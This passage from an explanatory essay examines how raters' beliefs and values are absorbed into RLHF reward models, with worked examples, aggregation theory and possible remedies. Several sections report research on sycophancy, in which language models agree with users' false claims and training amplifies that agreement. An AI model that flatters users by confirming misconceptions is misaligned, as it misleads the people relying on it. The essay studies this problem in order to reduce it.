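*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) draws a similar distinction in economics. It argues that trade based on different tastes is generally desirable because tastes cannot be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. Averaging the raters' risk estimates would give 11%, which would mislead everyone if the true risk is 5%. Averaging their values at least gives some weight to what each person wants.

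Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which better information would not be enough. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. Including it is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but a majority vote would remove it. The problem is how the developer combines the two groups' interests, and it can arise even when both groups fully understand the grant.

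A developer could give groups with different values separate scores. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a reward model that does this and also estimates how uncertain each group's preferences are. But a developer who inferred the groups from labels alone could mistake the wary raters for people with unusual values. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers should check whether raters' preferences are stable before fitting a reward model to each rater.

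### When absorbed beliefs do harm

Leaving raters' beliefs in the reward may do no harm if those beliefs are accurate and conditions stay the same. Suppose the socket repair injures one user in five, and the raters know this. The reward model learns to score recommending an electrician higher, which is good advice given the raters' values.

The reward model becomes wrong when the facts change, as with the labels for the clumsy car. If manufacturers add a safety device that makes the repair much safer, the model will still favour the electrician. To correct it, the developer needs new labels or a separate record of the old belief. A belief that was wrong from the start causes the same problem immediately.

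Training can make a small error much worse, because it steers the model towards answers that raters overrate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for a model that can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, their formula reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap).

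The reward gap is how much more reward agreeing earns than correcting, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.2 points. With a β of 10, a model that agreed with false claims 30% of the time before training will agree with them about 76% of the time afterwards. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training will do so about 7% of the time afterwards.

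### Sycophancy as a learned error

Researchers call this unwarranted agreement sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers using 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed the chance that they chose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

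This result doesn't show whether raters were mistaken or simply liked a supportive tone. A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives better evidence of mistakes. They collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that confirmed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The workers were judging answers to someone else, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on harder items. On the hardest items, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the false answer 45% of the time.

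The researchers made the false answers unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 candidates and selecting the one a reward model scored highest. So the experiment shows what could happen with a highly persuasive model, not how often raters are fooled in ordinary labelling.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false claim. A rater may like an answer that feels supportive even if she doesn't share the user's belief, or she may share the misconception and think the answer is correct. In the second case, a false belief clearly enters the reward. They conjecture that this happens more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test it.

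They tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each question, they added a false suggestion from the user, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, so the same reward model can have opposite effects on different questions.

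Human labels may be a smaller part of the problem than early work suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
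| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. The exception in Chatbot Arena is large and fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because people there vote on answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in topics and instructions, so this comparison is weak evidence for the conjecture. A language model judged both the claims and the answers, and it matched human verdicts on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked.

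Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy outside human labels. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, and correcting raters' beliefs would not prevent that increase.

Users may like sycophantic answers, which makes sycophancy harder to detect from ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them.

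Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the simplified example above, that penalty would be 0.2 points, which cancels the gap. But the developer needs a reliable way to recognize both false claims and agreement with them. The penalty can therefore remove errors the developer knows about, but not a misconception the developer shares with the raters.

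### The value behind a choice or the feature beside it

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate labels. If the users in a dataset are usually right, the labels are consistent with rewarding either accuracy or agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such a dataset may learn that agreement earns reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

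In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which of two such patterns language models pick up. They showed a model a series of choices made by a user. For example, the user might always choose an AI assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that promoted justice and used informal language. They then swapped the styles and asked the model whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoided harm or the formal one that promoted justice.

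The nine models predicted the choice that matched the user's value only 30% of the time. Otherwise they followed the style. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

People easily recognized the values in the researchers' descriptions. When told which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. The models had a harder task because they had to infer the value from examples. The models also did well when told which values the options represented, so inferring the value seems to have been the hard part.

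Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the test has no uniquely correct answer. Value and style always appeared together in the examples, so a user who cared only about formal language would have made the same choices. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of labels during training. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model will find the value behind a set of labels without help.

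The same design could separate beliefs from values. A developer could show a model the choices of raters who always send users to an electrician, tell it that a new safety device has made the repair harmless, and ask what those raters would choose now. A model that had learned "electricians are good" would wrongly predict that they would still choose the electrician.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer can try to keep false beliefs out of the reward in several ways, but most require information that ordinary labels do not contain.

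| Remedy | What the developer needs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for predictions and values separately | A short list of possible outcomes and good evidence of their probabilities | Important outcomes are missing from the list |
| Inform raters or change the question | Accurate facts, or wording that raters interpret as intended | Raters ignore, misread or tire of the instructions |
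| Show raters simulated outcomes | A simulator that the AI model cannot influence | The simulator is consistently wrong |
| Model what raters believe | Knowledge of what raters saw and how they interpreted it | Several combinations of belief and value fit the labels |
| Fit forecasts as a separate term, as in the bootstrapped return | Comparisons that show outcomes as well as actions | Nobody sees what happens after an answer |
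| Pool robustly, for instance with medians | Enough data to estimate each rater's position | Most raters make the same mistake |

Asking separately is the most direct of these. It can also overturn a choice on which all the raters agree, as when two raters have opposite reasons for preferring the repair instructions:

| | Believed risk of harm | Value of harm | Advantage of A over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
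| First rater | 30% | −5 | +1.5 |
| Second rater | 5% | −100 | +0.5 |
| Average belief and average value | 17.5% | −52.5 | −4.9 |

The first rater thinks harm is likely but hardly minds it, while the second thinks it unlikely but minds it a great deal. Their labels agree, so they give a reward model no sign of a problem. Yet B is clearly better if we average the raters' beliefs and values separately.

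Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe a similar agreement between two men to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each prefers to fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five in six. They can't both be right, because one man wins and the other loses, and their average result is −2 whatever the odds. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that depends on contradictory beliefs.

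They ask society to follow a unanimous verdict only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that under a condition of this kind, society's beliefs must be a weighted average of individual beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of individual values. They also cite Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 discussed experts asked for both probabilities and values. He preferred to average the two separately, even if the result contradicted the experts' unanimous choice.

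A developer with good evidence doesn't have to average the beliefs at all. The score of an answer can be

sum over outcomes of (best available probability of the outcome) × (raters' average value for it).

If accident records put the risk at 5%, A is better by 2.9 points according to the two raters' average values. If the records later change, the developer can update the probability without collecting new labels.

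This method works best for questions with a few clear outcomes, such as whether a repair succeeds. An essay or a long conversation can have too many effects to list. A rater's values can also depend on further predictions. For example, a rater who gives "a day without power" a low value may be assuming that the food in the freezer will spoil. Someone also has to decide whether one rater's −100 means twenty times as much as another's −5.

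Averaging beliefs can fail even when raters agree about the risk. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses what Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", where people agree on a probability only because they have different private information. Suppose one rater notices that the house has old wiring, and another notices that the user can't switch off the power. Each puts the risk at 5%, so the average is also 5%. Someone who had noticed both might put it at 50%. The developer would learn this only by letting the raters share their reasons.

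A developer who doesn't trust any single probability could use a range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a result by Danan and colleagues for people whose beliefs are sets of probabilities. If a group must respect unanimous choices whenever its members have the same tastes, every probability in the group's set must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. For the confident and wary raters, the range could run from 5% to 20%. A cautious developer could then judge A by its worst score in that range, which is 0, and choose the electrician. But the range wouldn't account for a true risk of 40%.

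### Changing what raters judge

Rewording the question takes much less work than collecting probabilities. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether raters can learn to judge clips the way a reward model assumes. Participants learned a delivery game like the one Knox and colleagues used, then rated clips from it. The researchers tried to get them to judge by either partial return (the reward on screen) or regret (the shortfall from the best play). The table shows whether their labels were significantly closer to the intended formula than a control group's.

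| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught raters the formula | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the formula, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |
| Changed the question in a game with random events | 10 | Not tested | No |

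Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved raters towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In the game with random events, the researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that raters would consider how good the final position was. Labels moved significantly towards regret instead. A developer should therefore test a new question before relying on it.

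The raters who learned to calculate regret and then switched games found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return. The researchers suspect fatigue. The statistical tests also compared individual labels. Most groups had nine or ten people, who each supplied about 50 labels, so one person's habits could have had a large effect on the results.

Labels that followed a formula more closely did not always produce a better reward model. Raters who learned partial return followed it closely, but their labels led to worse driving than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to identify the right reward from partial returns.

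These methods may do little for ordinary chatbot training, where raters usually judge one answer at a time. The researchers point out that the different formulas make the same predictions in that case, and they expect their approach to be more useful for longer tasks. Giving raters facts is more relevant to single answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's abilities, but they have not yet tested whether this improves a model trained entirely on human labels.

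### Should developers remove beliefs at all?

Raters often know things that the developer doesn't. A nurse judging advice about burns may reject an answer because she has seen patients follow it and get worse. If the developer asked her only how bad an infection would be, and took the probability of infection from a general medical text, the model could lose what she has learned from those patients about how risky the advice is.

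Removing raters' beliefs from their labels also gives the developer a great deal of power. Suppose raters disagree about an answer on rent control because they expect different effects on housing. A developer that replaces their forecasts with its own can change the result while claiming to respect their values. On contested questions, the developer could treat any unwelcome label as a factual mistake.

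A preference label looks the same whether it reflects a nurse's knowledge or another rater's superstition, so training rewards the model for satisfying both.

These objections apply less to a developer that records beliefs separately and keeps them. The nurse could choose an answer and state how likely she thinks an infection is. The developer could compare her predictions with what happens to patients, and give them more weight if they prove accurate. On rent control, it could publish the forecasts it used and show how the ranking of answers would change if it used the raters' forecasts instead. This costs more per label, so it makes most sense where a mistake could do serious harm and someone can eventually check the predictions. For most other questions, the developer will have to leave some of the raters' beliefs in the reward, and choosing raters who know the subject may improve the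 reward more than trying to remove their beliefs.
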